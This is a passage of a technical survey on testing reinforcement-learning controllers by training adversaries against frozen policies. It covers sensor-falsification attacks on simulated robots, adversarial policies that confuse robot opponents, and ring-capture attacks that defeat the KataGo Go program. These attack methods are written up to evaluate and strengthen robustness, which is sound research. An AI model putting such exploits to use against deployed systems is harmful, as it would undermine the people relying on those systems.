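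Last, Quick and colleagues took the best controller and the strongest adversary from each scheme, added a controller trained with random errors, and tested each controller against each adversary. Against their worst opponents, the arms-race controller still produced 7.9 per cent more power than the unsteered farm, while the controller trained with random errors produced 39 per cent less. The study also gives −32 per cent as another worst case. In one episode, an adversary made the rear turbine's power read as zero. The controller trained with random errors then turned the turbines so far that it would probably have broken real ones, while the arms-race controller gained 15.8 per cent against the same adversary.

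These figures are weaker evidence for the arms race than they appear. For each scheme, Quick and colleagues chose the controller with the best average against that scheme's own adversaries, then used the strongest of those adversaries in the final comparison, so the same adversaries served for both validation and testing. Each cell also covers only five episodes. Quick and colleagues stress that other training seeds would almost certainly give different results, so the zoo's failure to win, which seems to contradict the benefit of mixtures in laser tag, could be due to the seed.

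Which scheme produced the strongest adversary depends on the measure. The self-play adversaries did the most harm to the PyWake expert, and the controllers from their own scheme had the lowest average against them. But poor controllers would have a low average even against weak adversaries. The expert is an imperfect reference too, because by construction false readings can't reduce its output below the unsteered farm's, so it can't distinguish between two adversaries that both reach this floor. In the comparison across schemes, where all adversaries were tested against the same controllers and no floor applied, the arms-race adversary was the strongest.

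### Why passing is not worst-case robustness

A saved adversary learned to exploit some other controller's weaknesses. If the controller under test does well against a large pool of saved adversaries, it withstands disturbances that hurt other controllers, which may be called transfer robustness.

The cart from the section on random disturbances shows how little this can mean. Take two versions, one with a cautious gain of k = 0.5 and one with the nearly unstable gain of k = 1.9. The cautious cart corrects half its error at each step, so the worst adversary keeps pushing it away from the target. The worst adversary for the other cart, as before, pushes in the same direction as the correction. Each cart's error settles at the following distance, where lower is better:

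| | Adversary made for k = 0.5 | Adversary made for k = 1.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Cart with k = 0.5 | 2.00 | 0.67 |
| Cart with k = 1.9 | 0.53 | 10.0 |

Each cart does better against the other's adversary than against its own. An evaluator who tested the k = 1.9 cart only with the saved adversary from the k = 0.5 run would record an error of 0.53 and approve a controller whose worst-case error is 10. Testing with a hundred more adversaries from cautious carts would not change the result.

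A saved adversary can do more harm than one trained against the controller being tested, because training sometimes stops at a mediocre attack. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) studies attacks that remove some of a game-playing policy's available actions. An attack carried over from another seed had an effect of −1.032 on the victim's result, compared with −0.872 for attacks retrained against each victim. Saved adversaries therefore belong in the test even when the evaluator can train new ones. In the cart example, however, a saved adversary pushes in the pattern that defeats the k = 1.9 controller only if it came from a cart that also overshoots. An evaluator who has no such run has to train an adversary against the frozen controller.

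## Training a new adversary against the frozen controller

An adversary saved from another run can miss a weakness that only the controller under test has. A new adversary searches for that weakness directly, because it trains against this controller and is rewarded for lowering the controller's return. It also has an easier task than a co-trained adversary, because the frozen controller does not adapt to it.

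### One learner and a fixed machine

Suppose the machine is in state s, the controller takes action a with probability π(a | s), and the adversary applies disturbance w. If P is the simulator's rule for the next state s′, the adversary sees the machine move according to

P_π(s′ | s, w) = Σ_a π(a | s) P(s′ | s, a, w).

During co-training π keeps changing, so this rule changes too. With a frozen controller, the right-hand side stays fixed, and the controller is effectively part of the machine. The adversary receives −r at each step and has an ordinary single-learner problem, a Markov decision process. Any standard reinforcement-learning algorithm can work on it, and if there are few states and disturbances, dynamic programming finds the exact solution. In the wind game, an adversary facing a frozen lean of +1 only has to try each wind once to learn that −1 does more harm. The endless cycle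 of the alternating run cannot start because the controller never responds.

The solution is the best response to the controller, and the return against it is the worst-case return W(π, ε). A related quantity is the controller's exploitability,

E(π) = V* − W(π, ε),

where V* is the highest worst-case return that any controller can guarantee. In the wind game V* is 6, so the leaning controller has an exploitability of 6 − (−6) = 12 and the upright one an exploitability of 0. On a robot, evaluators know neither V* nor W. They replace W with the return against the strongest adversary they managed to train, which gives an approximate exploitability that can only be too low. If V* is unknown as well, they report the return alone.

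Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Model and Measurement Uncertainty*, apply this test to policies that decide each month whether a simulated prostate-cancer patient should take the drug abiraterone. The policy's only input is a blood marker. The score is the number of months before the tumour grows to 20 per cent above its original size. Each month, the adversary chooses how the tumour behaves from 32 alternatives. They hold each policy fixed and train a new adversary against it for 2,000 updates at every budget. They call the resulting score an "upper estimate" of the exact robust value, because a better adversary might have forced a lower score.

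Xie and colleagues' policies have a memory of earlier measurements. The formula above leaves this out, so for a controller with memory, s has to include the contents of that memory. Their adversary receives the same blood readings and past treatments as the policy and has its own memory, so it could in principle reconstruct the policy's memory. An adversary without memory would probably be weaker because it could not do this.

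### From one training run to a search

A full test takes six steps:

1. Fix the channel, the budget and what the adversary observes.
2. Freeze everything that affects the controller's actions. Many controllers rescale their sensor readings by a running mean and spread, and if these keep updating, the adversary can alter the controller it is supposed to test. The software that Andam and colleagues published saves these statistics together with the network.
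3. Train adversaries from several seeds and with several configurations, meaning combinations of learning rate and other training settings.
4. Save each adversary at intervals, because some get worse with further training, as in the Laser Tag experiments.
5. Pick the adversary with the lowest return, run it again on fresh episodes with new seeds, and report the second figure.
6. Compare that figure with the scores against random, saved and co-trained adversaries under the same budget, and use the lowest confirmed score as the bound on W.

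One of the runs can start from the co-trained adversary. It then begins with an attack of known strength, but it may stay close to disturbances the controller has already learned to resist. The other runs should start from random parameters.

Several runs are necessary because training often ends in a local optimum, where no small change to the adversary does more harm although a very different adversary would. Dong, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding*, give this as a reason to train a controller against a group of adversaries. Their method, ROLAH, is for training, but one of their theorems also helps a tester. Suppose that an adversary drawn at random has a probability of at least p of being nearly as harmful as the worst one. Then m independent draws all miss with probability at most (1 − p)^m, and to keep this below δ the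 evaluator needs

m ≥ log δ / log(1 − p).

With p = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, m is 299, which matches the 300-trial rule. For randomly drawn neural networks, p is unknown and probably tiny, and Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the constants it depends on are hard to estimate. The formula is more useful if each draw is a whole training run. If one run in ten finds the strongest attack, 29 runs have a 95 per cent chance of finding it at least once, but five runs have a 59 per cent chance (0.9⁵) of missing it every time.

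They also claim that about r/h adversaries are needed, where r is the largest possible difference between adversaries and h is the permitted error, provided the adversaries differ enough from one another. But their theorem proves only that such a set has at least r/h members, so it puts no upper limit on the number an evaluator may need. A simpler result of theirs is sound. If every member of the group can become any permitted adversary, the lowest return the group can reach is the same as for one perfectly trained adversary. Training many adversaries makes the search more reliable, but it doesn't make the test harsher than the definition of W.

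### Checking the strength of the attack

An evaluator can't measure how far an adversary is from the best response, but four checks can reveal a weak one.

The first check is to plot the return against the adversary's training steps. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the return is 2,900 after one million steps, 2,100 after two million, 1,400 after four million and 1,350 after eight million. An evaluator who stopped at two million steps would have reported a bound at least 750 too high. The drop of only 50 over the last four million steps suggests that further training would lower the return little in this run, although a run with another seed might still go lower.

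Agreement across seeds addresses that doubt. If five adversaries trained from different seeds all cut the controller's return to between 1,350 and 1,420, the attack is at least repeatable. If one cuts it to 1,350 and the other four leave it near 2,700, the strongest attack is hard to find, and an even stronger one may be rarer still. Differences are harder to interpret when the controller's seed varies too. Xie and colleagues trained three treatment policies on unaltered tumour behaviour. In simulations with that behaviour, the policies kept the tumour in check for 50.3, 50.3 and 50.4 months. When an adversary chose the behaviour every month, the averages fell to 14.9, 16.0 and 21.5 months. The third policy may be more robust, or its adversary may have learned less. Running the other two adversaries against the third policy would be a quick way to look for a lower score, but training several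 new ones against it would be better.

The third check is whether the score rises when the adversary's budget grows, because a larger budget can never raise the true worst-case return. In the treatment study, the budget ρ is the fraction of months in which the adversary chooses the tumour's behaviour, which is random in the other months. As expected, the mean score of the same three policies fell from 45.7 months at ρ = 0 to 44.2, 39.1, 31.0 and 17.5 months at ρ = 0.1, 0.25, 0.5 and 1. But the score of AT50, a clinical rule that stops the drug when the blood marker has halved and resumes it when the marker returns to its original level, rose from 19.04 months at ρ = 0 to 19.13 at ρ = 0.1. The true worst case at ρ = 0.1 cannot be higher than 19.04 months, because an adversary that chose at random would match that score. The difference is small enough to be sampling error, but the trained adversary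 did no measurable harm at that budget. If a score rises with the budget, the evaluator should rerun the adversary from the smaller budget under the larger one, which also permits it.

Last, the evaluator can run the same attack program on a controller known to be weak. The cart with gain k = 1.9 is suitable because its worst-case error is exactly 10. If the attack drives the cart to an error of 9.8, it works, at least on an easy problem. An attack that typically produces an error near 2.29 does no better than random pushes and probably contains a bug.

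Such bugs can survive for years. Andam and colleagues found one in widely copied code that searches for the false sensor reading that most changes the controller's action. The search starts from the true reading, where the slope it follows is zero, so it needs random noise to move. A coding mistake made the noise far too small early in training, and later programs inherited the mistake. That code used the search to train the controller. The same mistake in an attack would make every controller look robust, but running the attack on a weak controller would expose it.

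### A search with 2,328 adversaries

Andam and colleagues (September 2026) ran the largest search of this kind in the recent literature. Their adversaries falsify sensor readings, so the results do not cover pushes or changed physics. They use the same limits on each reading as Zhang and colleagues. Of the three attacks introduced earlier, SA-RL outputs the false readings directly, and Robust SARSA picks readings that lead the controller to an action with a low estimated value. PA-AD's policy outputs a harmful action for the controller to take, and a separate calculation then finds the false readings, within the budget, that bring the controller's action closest to it. On the Hopper, this policy chooses three torques instead of eleven readings.

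The PA-AD search covered all 432 combinations of six learning rates for the policy, six for its value estimate, two network types, three levels of randomness and two limits on the size of an update. With three seeds each, these configurations account for 1,296 of the 2,328 adversaries. It is unclear from the paper whether the three seeds belong to the adversaries or to the three controllers trained with each method. If they belong to the controllers, each frozen controller faced only 776 adversaries.

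Each SA-RL and PA-AD adversary trained for two million steps, the same number as the controllers, and each attack then ran for 1,000 episodes. Testing six training methods took about 8,292 CPU-hours per simulated robot, or about 36 minutes per adversary. A 64-core computer running continuously would need more than five days for each robot. These figures exclude the CPU time for training the controllers and choosing their settings.

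Andam and colleagues found that attack settings seldom transfer between controllers. They ran the 432 PA-AD configurations against six defences, listed the strongest 5 per cent for each (about 22 configurations), and found that the lists barely overlapped. They measured the overlap by Jaccard similarity, the number of configurations on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two lists of 22 that share four entries, for example, have a similarity of 4/40 = 0.1, while lists drawn at random would share about one entry.

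The finding is plausible, but the comparison lacks a baseline. If many configurations are almost equally strong, which ones make the list depends on chance, and even two searches against the same controller might overlap little. It would be more informative to measure how much higher the controller's return is when the evaluator uses the best configurations found against another controller instead of those found against this one.

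A smaller search may find attacks nearly as strong as the full search does, though the evidence covers only one attack, Robust SARSA, against controllers trained with one method. Random searches of 7, 14, 28 and 56 configurations never beat the complete grid, but they came closer to its strongest attacks as the number of configurations grew.

### Controllers trained with and without an adversary

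Two of the six training methods in the comparison use a learned adversary. SA-ATLA (alternating training with learned adversaries), which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2021, follows the same routine as RARL but uses an SA-RL adversary. PA-ATLA follows that routine with a PA-AD adversary. In the version that Andam and colleagues tested, each round ends with the controller's turn. In the wind game, the score against the co-trained adversary overstated robustness by 16 after the controller's turn.

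The other four methods do not train an adversary policy. SA-Reg penalises the controller if a small sensor error could change its action a lot. Radial trains the controller on a pessimistic estimate of the usual training objective, and WocaR-RL trains an extra network that estimates the worst-case value of each action. Advis, Andam and colleagues' method, reweights recorded episodes to estimate how the controller would have performed under attack. The table gives the return without an adversary, then the lowest return under any of the attacks.

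| Training method | Learned adversary | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-ATLA | yes | 5,401 → 343 | 3,261 → 869 | 6,132 → 222 |
| PA-ATLA | yes | 4,294 → 1,934 | 3,106 → 615 | 5,781 → 1,624 |
| SA-Reg | no | 4,903 → 3,796 | 3,555 → 1,129 | 6,129 → 401 |
| Radial | no | 4,054 → 4,028 | 3,487 → 859 | 3,114 → 543 |
| WocaR-RL | no | 5,666 → −89 | 3,317 → 596 | 6,403 → 185 |
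| Advis | no | 4,781 → 4,111 | 2,600 → 1,569 | 4,627 → 2,155 |

On HalfCheetah, SA-ATLA lost 94 per cent of its return and SA-Reg lost 23 per cent. SA-ATLA's return fell to 343 under SA-RL, the same type of attack it had trained against, with the same limit on sensor errors. A new adversary can therefore defeat a controller that trained against an adversary, even when both adversaries use the same kind of disturbance.

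Training with an adversary did not always give worse results. On Walker2d, PA-ATLA, which trained with an adversary, had a return of 1,624 under attack, while SA-Reg, which did not, had only 401. On HalfCheetah, returns fell most steeply for WocaR-RL, which also trained without an adversary. The table is better evidence that undisturbed returns predict robustness poorly. On Walker2d, WocaR-RL has the highest return without an adversary and the lowest under attack.

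PA-ATLA's result on Walker2d also shows why one type of attack is not enough. The strongest PA-AD adversary, the type PA-ATLA trained with, reduced the controller's return to 3,737, while Robust SARSA reduced it to 1,624. An evaluator who used only PA-AD would have reported a bound more than 2,100 too high, despite training 1,296 adversaries.

Across the 18 combinations of method and robot, Robust SARSA produced the lowest return in ten, SA-RL in seven and PA-AD in one, although PA-AD accounted for more than half of the adversaries. Some differences were small (3,796 against 3,797 for SA-Reg on HalfCheetah), so these counts are only a rough guide. Still, they suggest that an evaluator with limited compute should add a second and third type of attack before trying hundreds of settings for the first.

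The figures have several weaknesses. Andam and colleagues are promoting Advis, which has the highest return under attack on all three robots. They chose each method's configuration by its return under the same attacks they report, which can inflate the results. They also left out the SA-Reg penalty that earlier work combined with the other methods, so the two ATLA methods may do better in their original form.

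Another problem is that the reported scores are interquartile means, which ignore the lowest and highest quarters of the episodes, whereas W is an expected return over all of them. The difference can be large. SA-Reg's 401 on Walker2d has a standard deviation of 2,097, so some episodes must have scored far more. If, for illustration, every episode scored either 400 or 6,100, about one in six would have to score 6,100 to give that standard deviation, and the ordinary mean would be about 1,300. PA-ATLA's lead over SA-Reg might then be much smaller than it looks.

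The main gap is that the paper doesn't report returns against the co-trained adversaries, so we can't tell how much those returns overstated robustness. On HalfCheetah, the published table is consistent with SA-ATLA's controller having earned 5,000 against its own training partner, which would make that score badly misleading, or 400, which would make it nearly right.

### One final adversary per controller

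Few studies search this widely. Wu and colleagues' UACER paper (December 2025) and *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (September 2026), which presents a method called RACER, both end with a test of this kind. Each test trains what appears to be a single adversary against each frozen controller and reports the return, averaged over five controllers per method. Both papers also mention continuing to train an adversary, so the one used in the test may have started from the one trained alongside the controller. The adversaries apply forces to the robot's body, as in RARL.

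| Training method | Walker-Run | Cheetah-Run |
|---|---|---|
| RARL | 257.7 ± 50.3 | 268.1 ± 52.0 |
| QARL | 253.5 ± 46.6 | 292.9 ± 42.1 |
| RACER | 299.9 ± 46.7 | 310.1 ± 27.0 |
| UACER | 342.0 ± 8.5 | 312.6 ± 30.4 |

RACER and UACER both build on QARL, which makes the adversary more rational as training goes on. The two papers come from the same group and give identical figures for RARL and QARL, to the third decimal, so they are not independent evidence that the older methods are weaker. The UACER paper defines the ± in its results as a standard error, while the RACER paper defines it as a standard deviation. If it is a standard deviation, which favors the new methods, RACER's lead of 42 over RARL on Walker-Run has a standard error of about 31, so it could be chance. UACER's lead of 84 has a standard error of about 23 if the ± is a standard deviation and 51 if it is a standard error.

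In a third task, Cartpole-Balance, the highest possible return is 500. The RACER paper reports 497.8 for RARL, 498.3 for QARL and 498.5 for RACER. The adversary did almost no harm to any of them, perhaps because its force limit was only 0.005, so the scores are weak evidence of which controller is most robust. Two other methods scored 238 and 301, but their adversaries acted through the robot's motor commands instead of pushing on the pole. If they also did so in the final test, these two controllers faced a different disturbance budget, and their scores do not belong in the same ranking as the other three.

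Neither paper reports testing a new adversary against controllers trained by soft actor-critic (SAC), the ordinary learning algorithm underneath these methods. The stated reason is that SAC has no adversary. But a controller trained alone can still be tested against a new one, and Pinto and colleagues ran this comparison in 2017. The test would also have shown whether the adversary could hurt a presumably weak controller. If it could not, its failure to hurt RACER would be little evidence that RACER is robust.

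With one adversary per controller, the reported returns are still valid upper bounds on the worst-case return, apart from sampling error, but it is unknown how loose they are. The experiments on sensor errors suggest that the gap could be large, and that it could differ between methods, which would distort the ranking.

### When the worst case seems too pessimistic

A common objection to this test is that real disturbances, such as wind, are not chosen to exploit the controller. A machine may never meet the sequence of disturbances that a trained adversary finds, so preparing for it may worsen everyday performance. Dong and colleagues give the example of a helicopter controller trained against an adversary that can set physical parameters to impossible values. The controller learns to handle those values better but performs worse in real conditions. ROLAH therefore averages over the k worst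 adversaries in its group during training instead of using only the single worst.

If a test produces impossible conditions, the adversary's budget is wrong and needs correcting. Under a realistic budget, the worst-case return is a lower limit, not a forecast, so it should be reported beside the average return under random disturbances. Ordinary conditions can also come close to the worst case. An error in the friction coefficient acts in the same direction for as long as the robot walks, and gusts that happened to match the natural rhythm of the k = 1.9 cart would have much of the adversary's effect.

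An evaluator can also give the adversary partial control. The treatment study does this with ρ, and the outcome affects a practical choice. The table compares AT50 with continuous treatment, in months before the tumour passed the limit:

| Share of months the adversary controls | AT50 | Continuous treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.0 | 16.1 |
| 0.5 | 15.5 | 14.6 |
| 1 | 11.7 | 12.7 |

AT50 is better in the first two rows and worse in the last. A reader who thinks a fully hostile tumour is unrealistic can disregard the last row, but AT50's advantage then depends on that judgement. The rows also come from separately trained adversaries, so a stronger adversary could move the point where the order reverses.

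Engineers can also make the result useful by shrinking the adversary's budget until the controller meets its requirement. Suppose a Hopper must keep a return of 1,500. Under Robust SARSA attacks with sensor-error limits of 0.05, 0.075 and 0.1, the Advis controllers of Andam and colleagues had returns of 2,006, 1,613 and 1,116, so they meet the requirement at 0.075 but not at 0.1. The SA-Reg controllers had returns of 1,366, 1,363 and 1,079, so they fail at all three limits. The engineer can compare these limits with the error range on the sensor's data sheet. The threshold is optimistic, because a stronger attack may succeed with a smaller budget. At 0.075, SA-RL reduced the Advis controllers' return to 1,569, just above the requirement.

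If the engineer then retrains the controller against the attack that defeated it, a high return against that attack is only an upper bound on the new controller's worst-case return, as with Orca and its bandwidth traces. The engineer has to freeze the new controller and search for an attack again.

### What a failed attack leaves open

A failed attack does not prove that a controller is robust. The three types of attack barely lowered the returns of Radial's controllers on HalfCheetah, which earned 4,054 without an adversary. Their lowest returns under the attacks were 4,028, 4,033 and 4,037. Raising the limit on sensor errors also had little effect. Under Robust SARSA, the return was 4,035 at a limit of 0.05, 4,036 at 0.075 and 4,028 at 0.15.

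Results from three different attacks support this finding, and the same programs reduced SA-ATLA's return to 343 on the same robot with the same budget, so they can do serious harm. But all three might miss the same weakness. It would help to raise the limit far beyond 0.15 until the controllers fail. If the attacks lower the return at 0.3 or 0.5, they can exploit these controllers, and the flat results at smaller limits become more convincing. If the return stays at 4,000 however large the errors are, the attack is probably faulty, because a controller with useless sensor readings should not run well.

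A proof needs a different kind of calculation, such as convex relaxation, which several of the methods in the comparison use in training. It computes a range that contains the network's output for every reading within the budget. If the range for a torque in some state is 0.20 to 0.30, no adversary with that budget can make the controller output 0.35 there, however long it trains. This guarantee covers only one decision in one state. A guarantee on the return would require tracking the effects of every permitted error through all the states a robot could reach in 1,000 steps.

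The limits can also be much wider than what an adversary can achieve. When Andam and colleagues compared convex relaxation with a direct search for the most harmful reading, the two estimates were far apart. The search may have missed the worst reading, and the relaxation may have included changes that no reading can cause, so the true value lies between them.

Without such a proof, the strength of a negative result depends on how thoroughly the evaluator searched. For example, an evaluator can report that none of 30 adversaries from three types of attack, each trained for eight million steps, lowered the return below 1,350 at a given budget. The evaluator can also report that the same programs defeated a controller known to be weak. Another evaluator can then repeat the search, extend it and perhaps find a lower return.

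## Testing against league opponents not met in training

When the disturbance is another player, it is limited by the rules of the game instead of a maximum force. An opponent can lower the controller's win rate by playing well, as a strong human would, or by exploiting a mistake that this particular controller makes. A controller that loses to better players needs more general skill, while one that loses to a poor player with a single trick needs that specific mistake fixed.

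An evaluator can find out which has happened by having the opponent play against others. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary against KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The adversary won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings but lost to human amateurs, so it can't have beaten KataGo by playing Go well.

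A controller's exploitability is easier to bound in a game than on a robot, because the best return that any controller can guarantee can sometimes be worked out from the game's symmetry. If both players have the same options and swap sides between games, the best guaranteed win rate is 50 per cent, counting a draw as half a win. No player can guarantee more, because the opponent could be an exact copy. If the game is also finite, some mixture of strategies guarantees 50 per cent. With one search setting, KataGo lost 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games. If each side played both colours equally often, KataGo's exploitability at that setting is at least about 47 percentage points.

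### From self-play to leagues

Self-play trains the two sides alternately, as RARL does, and has the same risks of specialisation and forgetting. Fictitious self-play, as Gavin and Bronz describe it, reduces these risks by training each side against all of its opponent's past strategies. Many of those old copies are too weak or too strong to be of much use in training, so prioritised fictitious self-play draws each copy with a probability proportional to (1 − x)², where x is the learner's score against it. For example, if the learner scored 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 against three copies, it would play them in about 1, 23 and 76 per cent of these games.

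A league includes opponents that aim to expose weaknesses rather than play well against everyone. AlphaStar, which reached grandmaster level in the strategy game StarCraft II in 2019, trained its main agents alongside such opponents, called exploiters. Some exploiters trained only to beat the current main agents, while others looked for weaknesses across the whole league. Once an exploiter exposed a weakness, the main agents could repair it by practising against that exploiter.

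That practice makes the exploiter a training opponent, so a later win against it is weak evidence of robustness. The same is true of every other agent in the league, because the members have shaped each other through their games. Policies linked by copying, further training or practice games form one lineage, so a league of thirty agents is a single lineage. A held-out opponent has to come from a different one.

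### Robots that lost to an opponent on the floor

Training against past copies does not expose a policy to strategies that none of the copies used. *Adversarial Policies* demonstrated this in 2019 with published policies for simulated robot games. These policies had trained in pairs against randomly chosen old versions of their opponents, for between 680 and 1,360 million time steps. The experimenters froze each policy and trained five new attackers against it, using different random seeds, and kept the best. Each attacker trained for 20 million steps, or 1.5 to 2.9 per cent as long as the policy it attacked.

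In You Shall Not Pass, a runner tries to get past a blocker to a finish line. The normal blocker stopped the runner in 47 per cent of games. The attacker, playing as the blocker, stopped it in 86 per cent, although it never stood up. It fell into a contorted position on the ground, and the runner fell over without being touched. Blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1 per cent of games, so unfamiliar behaviour alone did not defeat the runner.

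The attackers did less well in other games. In Sumo Humans, where the first player to fall loses, the attacker knelt in the middle of the ring. One of the three victims fell over in 88 per cent of games while trying to tackle it. Against the other two, the attackers won only 62 and 45 per cent of games, less than the best ready-made opponents did. In the penalty shoot-out Kick and Defend, the attackers beat most victims more often than the ready-made opponents did, but even random or motionless opponents won up to 30 to 50 per cent of games. The attackers performed poorly in Sumo Ants, a game between four-legged robots.

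The experimenters suggest that the four-legged ants are harder to attack because the attacker controls fewer of the numbers the victim observes, 15 joint positions instead of 24. But four legs also make a robot harder to topple, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

They also tested whether the attacker in You Shall Not Pass, which plays the blocker, won by affecting what the runner saw. They replaced the runner's readings of the blocker's position with fixed values from a typical starting position, then ran the same attacker again. The table gives the runner's win rates.

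| Runner | Against the normal blocker | Against the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the blocker | 53% | 14% |
| Does not see the blocker | 22% | 99% |

The attacker became almost harmless when the runner could not see it. It had therefore won by confusing the runner's policy, since physical obstruction would have worked whether or not the runner could see the attacker.

The experimenters continued training the runner against this attacker, whose win rate fell from almost 90 per cent to about 10, but the runner lost its ability to play against the normal blocker. When the runner trained against both, the normal blocker still won 57 per cent of games, about ten points more than before. The experimenters then repeated the attack on the retrained runners, and the new attackers won at least as often as the original one had. These attackers lay on the ground and tripped the runner, so the extra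 training may have protected it against the first kind of attack but not against another.

### Circular matchups and single ratings

No ranking from best to worst fits all four win rates in the table. The attacker beats the runner that sees, the runner that sees narrowly beats the normal blocker, the normal blocker beats the runner that cannot see, and the runner that cannot see beats the attacker.

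A rating system such as Elo, which comes from chess, gives each player one number and predicts a result from the difference between two players' numbers. If the normal blocker and the attacker had different ratings, both runners should do worse against the one with the higher rating. In the table, one runner does better against the normal blocker than against the attacker and the other does worse, so no choice of ratings can predict even the direction of both differences.

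A good average can also hide a serious weakness. Suppose a controller wins 90 per cent of its games against each of 99 opponents and loses every game against the hundredth. Its average is 89.1 per cent, and its rating would be almost the same without the hundredth opponent. But anyone who learned that opponent's strategy could beat the controller every time.

Even a highly skilled player can be part of such a cycle. KataGo beats human professionals, the adversary beats KataGo, and amateurs beat the adversary. This contrasts with an argument cited by Wang and colleagues that results in games like Go become less circular as players improve.

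### Counting the steps an attacker needs

If attackers eventually beat every controller, their final win rates may not show which controllers are more robust. In 2022, Czempin and Gleave therefore measured how many training steps an attacker needed before it outperformed its victim. For each training method, they trained five victims with different seeds and attacked each with three new adversaries, for a total of 15 attacks per method. The victims trained for 25 million steps and the attackers for up to 50 million.

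In Laser Tag, attackers on average overtook self-play victims after fewer than 15 million steps, less than 60 per cent of the victims' own training. The population-trained victims had practised against 20 to 80 opponents, and with 80 the attackers needed almost twice as many steps. But each opponent trained for as long as the victim, so using 80 opponents required 81 times as much training as the victim alone.

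Population training looks better than self-play when the methods are ranked by steps to an attacker's first success, but worse when they are ranked by the attackers' average return at the end of training. With more training, attackers eventually outperformed the population-trained victims on average, while their average performance against the self-play victims deteriorated. This deterioration probably reflects unstable attack training more than robust victims, which is another reason to score each attack by its strongest checkpoint. The self-play victims also varied widely from seed to seed, so results for each victim are more informative than the average alone.

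In Simple Push, where a player has to work out which of two landmarks is the target, the attack worked only after the experimenters added a message channel. The messages had no effect on the game or the rewards, and a perfect player would have ignored them. With 50 or more possible messages, attackers learned to confuse their victims. An evaluator should therefore let opponents influence every input they could influence once the controller is in use, even one that looks irrelevant to the task.

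Czempin and Gleave train new adversaries for their test, which they distinguish from the swap experiment by Vinitsky and colleagues, which used adversaries from other training runs. In a held-out league, the reserved agents correspond to the swapped adversaries and the exploiters to the new ones, so the two groups' scores should be reported separately.

### Attacks on superhuman Go programs

KataGo combines a trained neural network, which proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning, with a search through possible continuations. The amount of search is measured in visits. Wang and colleagues kept KataGo frozen and trained an adversary that also searched, using KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. When KataGo played without search, the first successful adversary tricked it into passing too early. After the experimenters added a rule against early passing, this adversary lost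 all 1,000 games.

They then repeated the attack on the patched program. The new adversary, trained with about 14 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo, learned to get it to build a large ring of stones and then capture the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. More search helped only partly, since the adversary still won 72 per cent of 50 games when KataGo used 10 million visits per move.

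From December 2022, KataGo's developer started a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. A network from May 2023, using 32 visits, won all 50 games against the original adversary. After further training against the defended networks, the adversary won 47 per cent of 400 games against the same May 2023 network using 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried to exhaust the possible attacks by alternating attack and defence for nine rounds. With at least 16 visits of search, the final program usually beat every adversary it had trained against, but new adversaries could still beat it. The next adversary trained used 26 per cent as much computation as the defended program and won 42 per cent of games even when the program used 65,536 visits. Another adversary, trained separately from the nine rounds, used less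 than 5 per cent as much computation and won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits, but only 4 per cent at 4,096. The nine rounds therefore gave partial protection that depended on the attacker and the amount of search.

The separately trained adversary was only partly independent, because it started from an early checkpoint of the same adversary that began the nine rounds. It too learned to attack rings. Tseng and colleagues also used that checkpoint to train an adversary against the KataGo network of December 2023. It found a different weakness, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and won 91 per cent of games at 512 visits. They chose the early checkpoint to encourage exploration, and the result is a reason to start exploiters from several points rather than always from the strongest known attack.

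They also replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer. Playing at 65,536 visits, the resulting program lost 78 per cent of its games against an adversary adapted to it, so the weakness can occur without a convolutional network. They suspect the cause is self-play, in which a program meets only an opponent that chooses moves as it does, but they did not test another training method.

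### Average and worst matchup for drone pursuers

In their 2026 drone study, Gavin and Bronz ran seven pursuer teams, some learned and some scripted, against five evaders in simulation, with 10,000 episodes per pairing. The results show how much the choice between an average and a minimum can matter. The table gives four of the teams, and its averages weight all five evaders equally.

| Pursuers | Type | Average catch rate | Lowest catch rate |
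|---|---|---|---|
| Trained against a pool, commanding thrust and rotation | Learned | 87.6% | 76.9% |
| Trained against a pool, commanding velocity | Learned | 55.7% | 17.7% |
| Proportional navigation with collision avoidance | Scripted | 52.6% | 20.0% |
| Trained against the latest evader only | Learned | 50.9% | 22.5% |

One team ranks first by both average and lowest catch rate, but the order of the other three reverses between the two measures. With 10,000 episodes per pairing, these differences are larger than sampling error, though they may still change with another training seed.

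The best team's lowest catch rate, 76.9 per cent, may not indicate a weakness. It came against the velocity-controlled evader, which crashed on its own in 14.3 per cent of episodes. If those crashes count as successes for the pursuers, as they do in the score used to choose training opponents, the figure rises to 91.2 per cent. The team's lowest result is then 88.7 per cent, against its own training evader. Gavin and Bronz did not train a new evader against the frozen team, so its worst-case catch rate could be far lower than even 76.9 per cent.

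### Five seen and five unseen opponents

Li, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Evaluation*, divided their opponents more explicitly. They developed strategies for a maritime capture-the-flag contest between teams of three. Each strategy is a Python program of 500 to 1,700 lines, not a learned controller. A language model repeatedly rewrites the program while a simulator scores the versions. These programs can overfit to known opponents, as learned controllers can.

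They compared FAMOU, their own system for evolving such programs, with ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve. Every final program played 20 games against each of ten opponents, five of which had been used to evolve it. The table gives average win rates over three runs with the same language model.

| System | Five seen opponents | Five unseen opponents |
|---|---|---|
| FAMOU | 74.3% | 61.7% |
| ShinkaEvolve | 78.0% | 34.2% |
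| OpenEvolve | 68.8% | 31.2% |

ShinkaEvolve scores highest against seen opponents but falls more than 27 points behind FAMOU against unseen ones. The unseen opponents may be harder, so the drop in score from seen to unseen opponents does not measure overfitting alone. But all three systems faced the same ten opponents, so greater difficulty alone would not readily explain why one system lost 13 points and another lost 44.

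FAMOU adds its own past champions to the pool of opponents and doubles the weight of the opponent it does worst against, much as prioritised self-play favours difficult opponents. This may explain its smaller drop. It also used more computation than the other two systems, because Li and colleagues matched the systems by number of iterations rather than by computation.

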